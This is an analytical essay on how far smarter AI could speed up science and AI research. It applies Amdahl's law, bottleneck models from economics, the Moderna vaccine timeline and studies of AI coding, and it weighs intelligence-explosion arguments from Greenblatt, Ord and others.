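Kelly thinks that "not much" would happen on the day after a superhuman AI appeared. He quotes a scenario that predicts otherwise, in which the AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build better ones. Kelly argues that even reading everything ever written about cells wouldn't reveal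 how they age, because the experiments that would show it haven't been done. Those experiments take days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A fast simulation of a cell doesn't remove the wait, because someone has to check it against real cells.

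Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, and he hopes the gain will be significant. He denies only that results would be instant. The expected gain depends on how much of the work consists of waiting.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can reduce the total time only so far, because the other parts still take as long as before. The same reasoning applies to any project whose steps are done one after another.

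Let a project take one unit of time, and let thinking take up a share p of it. The remaining share, 1 − p, is waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive or patients to recover. If thinking becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s instead of p, but the waiting takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

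The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the thinking becomes. The top row of the table corresponds to the cake in the first section, where a third of the work was done by hand.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
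| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Even if only a thousandth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster gets only about half of a proportionate gain. Mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table because it has few experiments, while most of biology belongs much higher up.

### Two days of design

Moderna's covid-19 vaccine was one of the fastest medicines ever developed, and the dates of its main stages are public. The timeline starts with Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence.

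| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's genetic sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch for trials | 13 January–7 February | 25 |
| Checking the batch and preparing the first trial | 7 February–16 March | 38 |
| Early trials, before the large one began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Final data, review and emergency authorisation in the US | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

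The whole process took 342 days. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days, so Americans would have had the vaccine on 16 December instead of 18 December.

The large trial shows why the rest took so long. About 30,000 volunteers received two injections 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second injection, or six weeks after the first. The researchers then had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. They announced the first result when 95 had fallen ill, 90 of whom had received a placebo.

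Thinking contributed more than the table shows. Scientists could design the vaccine in two days because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in a shape that trains the immune system well. Better thinking might have shortened those years. People's decisions also shortened the stages in the table. New vaccines had usually taken around ten years, but in 2020 companies started later trials before the earlier ones had ended, and made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

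### Fewer, better and parallel experiments

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed. *Think Twice* (2013), a published reply to Kelly, argues that a superior mind could shorten that too, by running experiments faster and more efficiently, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. It describes a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

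Shrinking an experiment can also make it quicker, but not proportionately. A physicist could drop a speck of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of one millimetre is about 56,000 times shorter than a fall from the tower, but only about 240 times quicker.

Choosing experiments well can help even more. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about ten years on average. Testing a mixture of half the remaining compounds each week halves the possibilities each time, so it takes ten weeks. An even faster method is to give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The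 researcher tests all ten at once and can identify the active compound after a single week, because the mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of its number are 1.

Thinking has cut ten years to one week without any change in the bacteria. This method works only if mixing the compounds doesn't alter their effects, but it shows that Kelly was wrong to treat the number of experiments as fixed. The savings are limited, because no method can finish before the first test does, and a project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last has to run them one after another.

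*Think Twice* also argues that people often overlook discoveries they could make with the evidence they already have. The Greeks and Romans had all the technology for a hot-air balloon, but there is no good evidence that anyone flew one before 1783. If similar discoveries remain, a better mind could make them with hardly any new data. Nobody knows how many remain, because they are obvious only in hindsight.

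The Second World War is the best historical evidence in the reply. Within six years, engineers developed or greatly improved radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and computers, although the physics of metal and uranium had not changed. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, but calls the figure subjective. It attributes the gain to more money, more scientists, harder work and better communication, all of which an AI with many copies might also have.

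However, a factor of three or four is far from instant, and the reply goes too far when it suggests that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds. To learn whether a treatment still protects people after ten years, researchers can wait ten years or find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result. Someone must first follow patients for years to show that the sign is reliable, but after that, every later trial can be short.

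### A century in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to estimate how much acceleration remains once such limits apply. He starts from an idea in economics. An air force needs both pilots and planes, so training more pilots won't help much if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes asking, in the same way, how much a little more intelligence would add if everything else stayed the same, and he calls the answer the *marginal return to intelligence*.

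He lists five things that can limit even a very intelligent mind. The outside world is slow, since processes in cells, animals and people take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists can't choose between their theories until someone builds a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits constrain what anyone can do, and he thinks rules or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, the laws of physics set limits that nothing can exceed.

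In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Even a million copies at ten times human speed could do as much thinking as ten million geniuses, so a tenfold speedup is tiny in proportion to the input. It would still be enormous by the standards of medicine, and he lists the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan among the likely results.

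Amodei gives reasons for expecting up to a tenfold gain. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long series of tests. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

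Amodei doesn't expect more because some experiments have to follow others. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one, though both would be about a hundredfold acceleration. Ten years leave time for many rounds of experiments, with hundreds of projects running side by side, while one year leaves time for very few. So he sees the time needed to run experiments one after another as the firm limit, and thinks the average pace can still be very high.

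By Amdahl's law, biology can speed up tenfold, as Amodei forecasts, only if thinking faster, running steps in parallel or skipping them can remove at least nine tenths of the time it now takes. The covid vaccines show how demanding that is. Amodei thinks regulators should have approved them in about two months instead of nine, but in Moderna's large trial, the two injections and the wait after them would have taken up six weeks of those two months.

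Some readers thought Amodei had underestimated how far AI could get around the limits he described. They argued that AI might go far beyond the level of a very good scientist and spend more thought on each obstacle than humanity has ever spent on anything. They also suggested that robots might run experiments ten times as fast as human hands, and that better tools might then help to build better tools. Amodei partly agrees. He expects intelligence to get around many obstacles in the long run, for example by replacing tests on live animals with tests on cells. He also expects AI to improve AI, but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine because other factors will limit it.

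The critics are right that nobody has shown these obstacles to be permanent, but shortcuts around them arrive after a delay. Researchers have to test a new laboratory method against the old one before anyone can rely on it, and a robot factory takes time to build. The delay is a much bigger problem for forecasts of change within weeks than for forecasts of change over decades.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) makes the opposite objection, that human failings, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects. The vaccine gives this some support too, because people removed many of the usual delays in 2020 only in response to a pandemic.

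### What infinitely productive machines would buy

Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a model for calculating the rate of progress per dollar of research spending from assumptions about AI.

In the model, research is a large set of tasks, such as designing a study, running equipment and writing up results. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. "Machines" here means everything a laboratory pays for apart from labour, including AI, microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more per dollar than a person would.

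Next, the model has to combine the tasks, and it does so with an adjustable kind of average:

rate of progress ∝ (average of output^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

The number θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one rises to a million. With θ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which rises from 1 to about 500,000. With θ = −1, it gives the *harmonic mean*, which rises to just under 2 because the unimproved task limits the combined output. The θ = −1 case is Amdahl's law again, since a task's output is the inverse of the time it takes, and the times add up. Jones uses θ = −1 for most of his examples.

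Finally, the laboratory divides its budget among the tasks to get the most progress. Jones assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines, because labour's share is about two thirds in American and international figures. On these assumptions, progress would be 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do.

To see where this number comes from, suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on people, and finishes a project every 12 months. With θ = −1 and the best possible budget, each kind of task takes the same share of the time as of the money, so machine tasks take 4 months and human tasks take 8. If the machine tasks became instant, the project would take 8 months, which is 1.5 times as fast and the largest gain that Amdahl's law allows from speeding up those tasks.

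But the laboratory no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it can hire 50 per cent more researchers. The human tasks then take 5⅓ months instead of 8, which is another factor of 1.5 and brings the total speedup to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The second gain assumes that 50 per cent more researchers do 50 per cent more work. If the extra researchers added nothing, the total would stay at 1.5.

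Jones also considers a case in which AI does half of the machine tasks and other machines, such as telescopes and centrifuges, do the other half. Infinitely productive AI then removes one sixth of the work instead of one third. Each of the two factors falls to 1.2, so progress becomes only 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If it takes over a quarter of them, the tasks left to people make up half of the original work, and the gain is 2 × 2 = 4. If it takes over 90 per cent, the tasks left to people make up a fifteenth of the original work, and the gain is 15 × 15 = 225. The middle column of the table shows these cases. The right-hand column applies the same formula to a laboratory in which half of the machine tasks stay as slow as they are now.

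| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Gain if all machine tasks become instant | Gain if half of them stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

The figure of 225 depends on all research equipment, including centrifuges and telescopes, becoming infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the machine tasks stay slow, replacing 90 per cent of researchers' work brings a gain of 18, and replacing all of it brings a gain of 36.

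In both columns, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few. Jones calculates that a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over roughly half of human research tasks, however clever it is. If more than half of those tasks require physical work in a laboratory, Amodei's millions of AI geniuses won't speed up research tenfold.

A small increase in the growth rate still makes a large difference over time. Jones notes that productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year has transformed living standards since the Industrial Revolution. Over 150 years, that rate would make people about 15 times richer, while growth of 2.6 per cent, about 1.44 times as fast, would make them about 50 times richer.

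The model gives only the immediate effect of better AI. Jones expects the long-run effect on growth rates to be smaller, because discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances. He also warns of a second bottleneck, in which slowly improving fields limit how much the wider economy benefits from those that improve fast.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results depend heavily on θ. When machines account for a third of spending, making them infinitely productive brings a gain of 1.5 if the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, 2.25 if θ is −1, and about 3.4 if θ is −½. If θ is 0, the gain has no upper limit.

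Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But the study compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines. A weak co-author may hold back a paper more, or less, than a slow instrument does.

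He also appeals to experience. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better than they did. AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein shapes but has so far done little to speed up drug design as a whole. These examples show that a vast improvement in one narrow task needn't vastly improve the overall result. They are weaker evidence for a ceiling. If θ is 0, there is no ceiling, yet making a task that counts for 1 per cent of the total a billion times more productive would raise the rate of progress by only 23 per cent.

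Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence sector, for everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, for everything that needs a person or machine on site. A restaurant, for example, needs both recipes and cooks, and improving only the recipes soon adds little to the meals. If the two sectors complement each other like this, each addition to intelligence raises output by less than the one before, and total output approaches a ceiling set by the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*.

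They cite evidence that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful, that advances per researcher have shrunk as the number of researchers has grown, and that the huge fall in the price of computing brought only moderate economic growth. Most of this evidence concerns differences within the human range, so we can learn little from it about a mind far outside that range. Their figure for how easily one sector can substitute for the other comes from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing, and nobody has measured it for intelligence.

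The ceiling is also fixed only if the physical sector doesn't change. An AI could raise it by designing cheaper robots or, as Kording and Marinescu allow, by turning physical tasks into virtual ones. If robots could build more robots, the physical sector might grow quickly too, though factories and mines would still limit how fast.

### What programmers gained

AI has changed daily work more in software than in any other field, and software is a useful test of whether bottlenecks appear in practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests a month per active developer.

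Not all of that increase came from AI. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, and with coworkers in the same month. Their cautious estimate is that the tools led to 1.46 times as many pull requests. The developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

The bottleneck moved to code review. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The company responded by having AI review more of the changes, raising the share from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards,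 which is reassuring, but this is a crude test of quality.

AI tools can increase coding much more than they increase finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised coding activity, measured by the number of saved sets of changes, by up to 180 per cent. The number of projects per developer rose by 50 per cent, and the number of released versions by only 30 per cent. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but their total use did not.

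The gap between 180 and 30 per cent is slightly misleading. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan business school, explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most independent AI agents, because those agents can't release software. Excluding these agents, the increase in coding activity was about 140 per cent, still far more than the increase in releases.

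Demirer and colleagues also estimated how well AI's output can make up for a shortage of human effort at the later stages. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution was 0.25, where 0 would mean that AI's output can't make up for the shortage at all. Jones's central case corresponds to 0.5. If his model used 0.25, infinitely productive machines would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.25. The comparison is rough because the two models divide up the work differently, but it suggests that Jones didn't exaggerate the bottlenecks, at least for software with the tools of early 2026.

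AI coding has continued to spread since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.5 million saved sets of changes credited to AI tools in public projects in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. According to the paper, such counts don't measure how much more usable software people produced.

Programmers mostly wait for other people, and a company can give some of those people's work to AI, as the company in the first study did with its code reviews. Kelly had in mind a different kind of delay, caused by processes such as cell growth that AI can't take over.

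### Fast searches and slow laboratories

One step of the scenario Kelly mocked has nearly happened. Many modern drugs work by latching on to a particular protein, and a small protein made to do this is called a *binder*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, protein engineers have typically needed months to design one from scratch for a new target. Without human help, Anthropic's models chose where the binder should attach to each target, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. In one case they did this in a 48-hour session with up to 12,500 hours of processor time on H100 chips.

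In a case study of the results, Adaptyv Bio judged Claude at least as good as an expert at using protein-design tools, but answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could now cure all diseases. A binder, a protein that sticks to its target, is only the start of a drug and may not work in a patient. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the design stage can save no more than the time that stage originally took. If a drug takes ten years to develop and its design takes six months of that, cutting the design to two days shortens the whole project by only about 5 per cent. The gain could be much larger if better designs meant fewer failures in later trials, since a failed trial can waste years.

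Anthropic's other biological result of 2026 came from a search of existing data. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database and, in 21 hours, found an unfamiliar enzyme system with repeated stretches of DNA like those of CRISPR. If an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's, the agents did about ten years of one person's work in less than a day. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

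How much of the thinking was Claude's is disputed. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

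When Anthropic announced the enzymes on 23 September, nobody knew what they do, and that was still true in early October. By then the question had been open for more than ten times as long as the search that found them had taken. Answering it will require experiments, and the system may have no practical use. With CRISPR, though, the longest delay was the 25 years before anyone saw what it could be used for, and waiting for cells to grow can explain only a small part of that.

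## How much would faster AI researchers speed up AI research?

AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, because their experiments run on computer chips. Unlike a better vaccine, a better AI system can also be better at doing AI research. Good based his idea of an intelligence explosion on this loop. If each round of research speeds up the next, a modest gain can compound into a very large one.

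The speedup can also fade as improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, and they take a year to double their own efficiency. The same chips can then do twice as much research, so the next doubling comes sooner only if it needs less than twice as much work. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If that pattern continued indefinitely, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

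### Three companies with the same computing power

Greenblatt and Lifland's 2025 thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compares three imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has less time and fewer people, and AutomatedCorp has far more of both.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
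| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a leading company | Some of the best, but mostly ordinary recruits | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

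AutomatedCorp, like NormalCorp, has 10 million chips for one calendar year, but its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. To them, the year would seem to last 50 years and the chips would seem 50 times slower, so the table lists 200,000 chips for 50 years. The factor of 50 already includes the gain from working around the clock. Running these researchers would take about a fifth of the company's chips.

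Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. NormalCorp has about 250 times as much labour as SlowCorp, and better people. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large, so Greenblatt expects it to make progress at least ten times as fast, and his best guess is 20 times. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff for 50 times as long, or 2,500 times the labour, so a factor of 20 is less than a hundredth of a proportionate gain. But algorithms would still improve as much in a year as they otherwise would in 20, at least until improvements became harder to find.

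Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled, but that AutomatedCorp would gain little, has to explain why extra thinking stops being useful at about the speed of human researchers. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our average ones. A sceptic among them could argue that faster researchers would hardly help, but would be wrong if SlowCorp really is much worse than NormalCorp. Unless we have some reason to think our position differs from the aliens', we should expect AutomatedCorp to improve on NormalCorp about as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp. By the same argument, anyone who expects SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little gain from AutomatedCorp.

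Greenblatt admits that the two steps differ in several ways:

- The more people work on something, the more they duplicate one another's work. To allow for this, the example cuts SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raises AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold, and treats each change as worth about a factor of three.
- A week may be an unfairly short time for people, who need a few days just to get started.
- A few brilliant researchers may matter more than all the rest. SlowCorp would then lose a lot by having none, while AutomatedCorp would gain less by having 200,000.
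- Companies try to balance their spending on staff and chips, and upsetting the balance may do more harm in one direction than good in the other. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water doesn't produce a hundred times the wheat.

Greenblatt doubts that the last point makes much difference. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. This has greatly shifted the balance between researchers and chips, but both are still useful.

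In the online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and asked what anyone would do with them. Today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. For example, a normal training run takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. A company that had always had few people and plenty of chips would have developed shorter runs and automated much more of its work. The reader thought such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but didn't know by how much. This is a serious problem for Greenblatt's factor of ten, since SlowCorp may seem hopeless mainly because its methods don't fit its resources.

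Another reader thought that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and favoured an estimate of a tenfold speed-up over a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that even with a severe penalty for working in parallel, having 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as a fivefold increase in speed, and that each worker would also be 50 times faster. A third reader doubted that thinking longer between experiments helps much. Researchers learn which ideas are promising mostly from the results of experiments, and AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp.

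### Can thinking replace experiments?

If faster researchers still have to wait for the same number of experiments, Amdahl's law applies to AI research as it does to biology. But good researchers can get more out of the same chips, for example by trying an idea on a small model first. How much this helps depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. They based the estimate on how strongly the companies shifted towards whichever became cheaper. If computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay, a company with an elasticity of 1 will use twice as much of it per researcher. With a higher elasticity, it will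 use more than twice as much, because computing power and researchers can readily replace each other. With an elasticity near zero, it will hardly change the mix, because neither is much use without the other.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which means halving the relative price of computing power would lead a company to use about six times as much per researcher. If that is right, a huge supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second estimate, which counted experiments close in size to the company's largest model instead of raw computing power, was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking without more large experiments would bring no extra progress.

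The two estimates differ because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest model needs a hundred times as many, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. One estimate counts calculations, so it shows companies buying more of something as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. The other counts large experiments, so it shows companies spending more on them even as they got more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

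The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 per cent of research and development computing went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. It also calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and both of them are among its co-authors.

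Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about getting around the shortage. They consider two obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They conclude that a runaway loop could happen anyway, because there may be ways around both. For example, better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If the amount needed for a given result falls to a third each year, an experiment that occupies 900 chips today will need 100 in two years.

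Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms don't let the company run more full-size experiments if it also trains larger models, because the experiments grow along with the models. Greenblatt answers that the company could instead settle on a model that needs perhaps a thousandth of the computing power and run many experiments close to that scale. Greenblatt estimates that this would give up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, AutomatedCorp could make that up in under three months.

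This would work only if researchers can learn what they need to know from small models. One critic in the discussion doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, because those models were too weak to show whether the idea worked. Greenblatt replied that many discoveries carry over from small models to large ones, such as the transformer, the design on which most language models are based. Both are right about some discoveries, and the speed-up depends on which kind matters more. Companies could find out by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, though the test would be expensive.

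### Two years, one year, half a year

Even if thinking can replace experiments, each improvement takes time to make. *Generation time* is Ord's term for the time between one AI system and the improved system that takes over the research. He uses a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research.

Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If their first doubling of computer speed takes two years, they then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

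Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to make and install the new chips. The table compares the two cases.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time taken with no minimum | Time taken with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 16 | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 months | 48 months |
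| 10 | about 1,000 | 47.95 months | 63 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes short of 48 months | 93 months |

With the minimum, computers are 32 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely quick but still ordinary exponential growth. If nothing else limited progress, they would still be a million times as fast in less than eight years. Ord notes that, in practice, each doubling of computer speed has needed more researchers and money than the last.

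Ord proves that when progress comes in steps, capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if it grows without limit and the generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the first 12,367 generations take just over ten years. But the total keeps growing without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations are complete.

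The size of each improvement matters little compared with how quickly the rounds get shorter. If they shorten fast enough, adding the same small amount each round is enough to reach infinity in a finite time. If every round takes a year, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so the total stays finite however large each finite improvement is.

Many economic models leave this out because they treat improvement as continuous. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current value. In a continuous model, it reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth year, more than three million. This growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

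Some rounds of improvement can already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the short rounds to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts don't change. For example, an AI that keeps rewriting its scaffold without improving the model inside it will probably not get far.

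Ord therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI systems replaced human researchers and the generation time fell. Once the generation time stopped falling, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off as it approached a ceiling. He lists several possible ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and couldn't predict everything or win a hopelessly unequal game.
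- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding to others would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program for the same computer.
- **Data.** Some skills depend on information that nobody has written down, and a system may be unable to learn them however clever it is.
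- **The starting point.** The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that stop progress before it reaches any of these limits.

Ord argues that an intelligence explosion could stop at any of the ceilings, not only the first. Two explosions could end at very different levels if they began with different kinds of AI. People who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational because they assume that only the first ceiling matters.

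### How strong is the loop now?

AI already does much of the routine work at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026. But it describes a gap between carrying out tasks that others have specified and deciding which problems are worth working on, as the most senior staff do. That gap may be closing. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which a model from April 2026 made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

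The effect on overall progress has been harder to find. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment.

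A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

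The two statements don't necessarily conflict. Three of the four models came out after Argon, and things may have changed since then. AI could also be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, if improvements have become harder to find. But the report describes a measured trend, while accounts of the interview give no figure for the speed-up. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of a speed-up, because a company can release more models without improving them any faster.

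METR's *Q* (2026), an August note on how much discovery has accelerated, describes a similar puzzle. Researchers had used a simple AI system to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR would have expected such tools to speed up progress overall and couldn't see why they hadn't. One possible reason is that AI helps most with the parts of the work that are easy to check, leaving the other parts as the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI also starts to improve those other parts.

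Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Over the past few years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled annually, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the acceleration, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort. The estimated threshold is a 15 per cent gain in research productivity per point.

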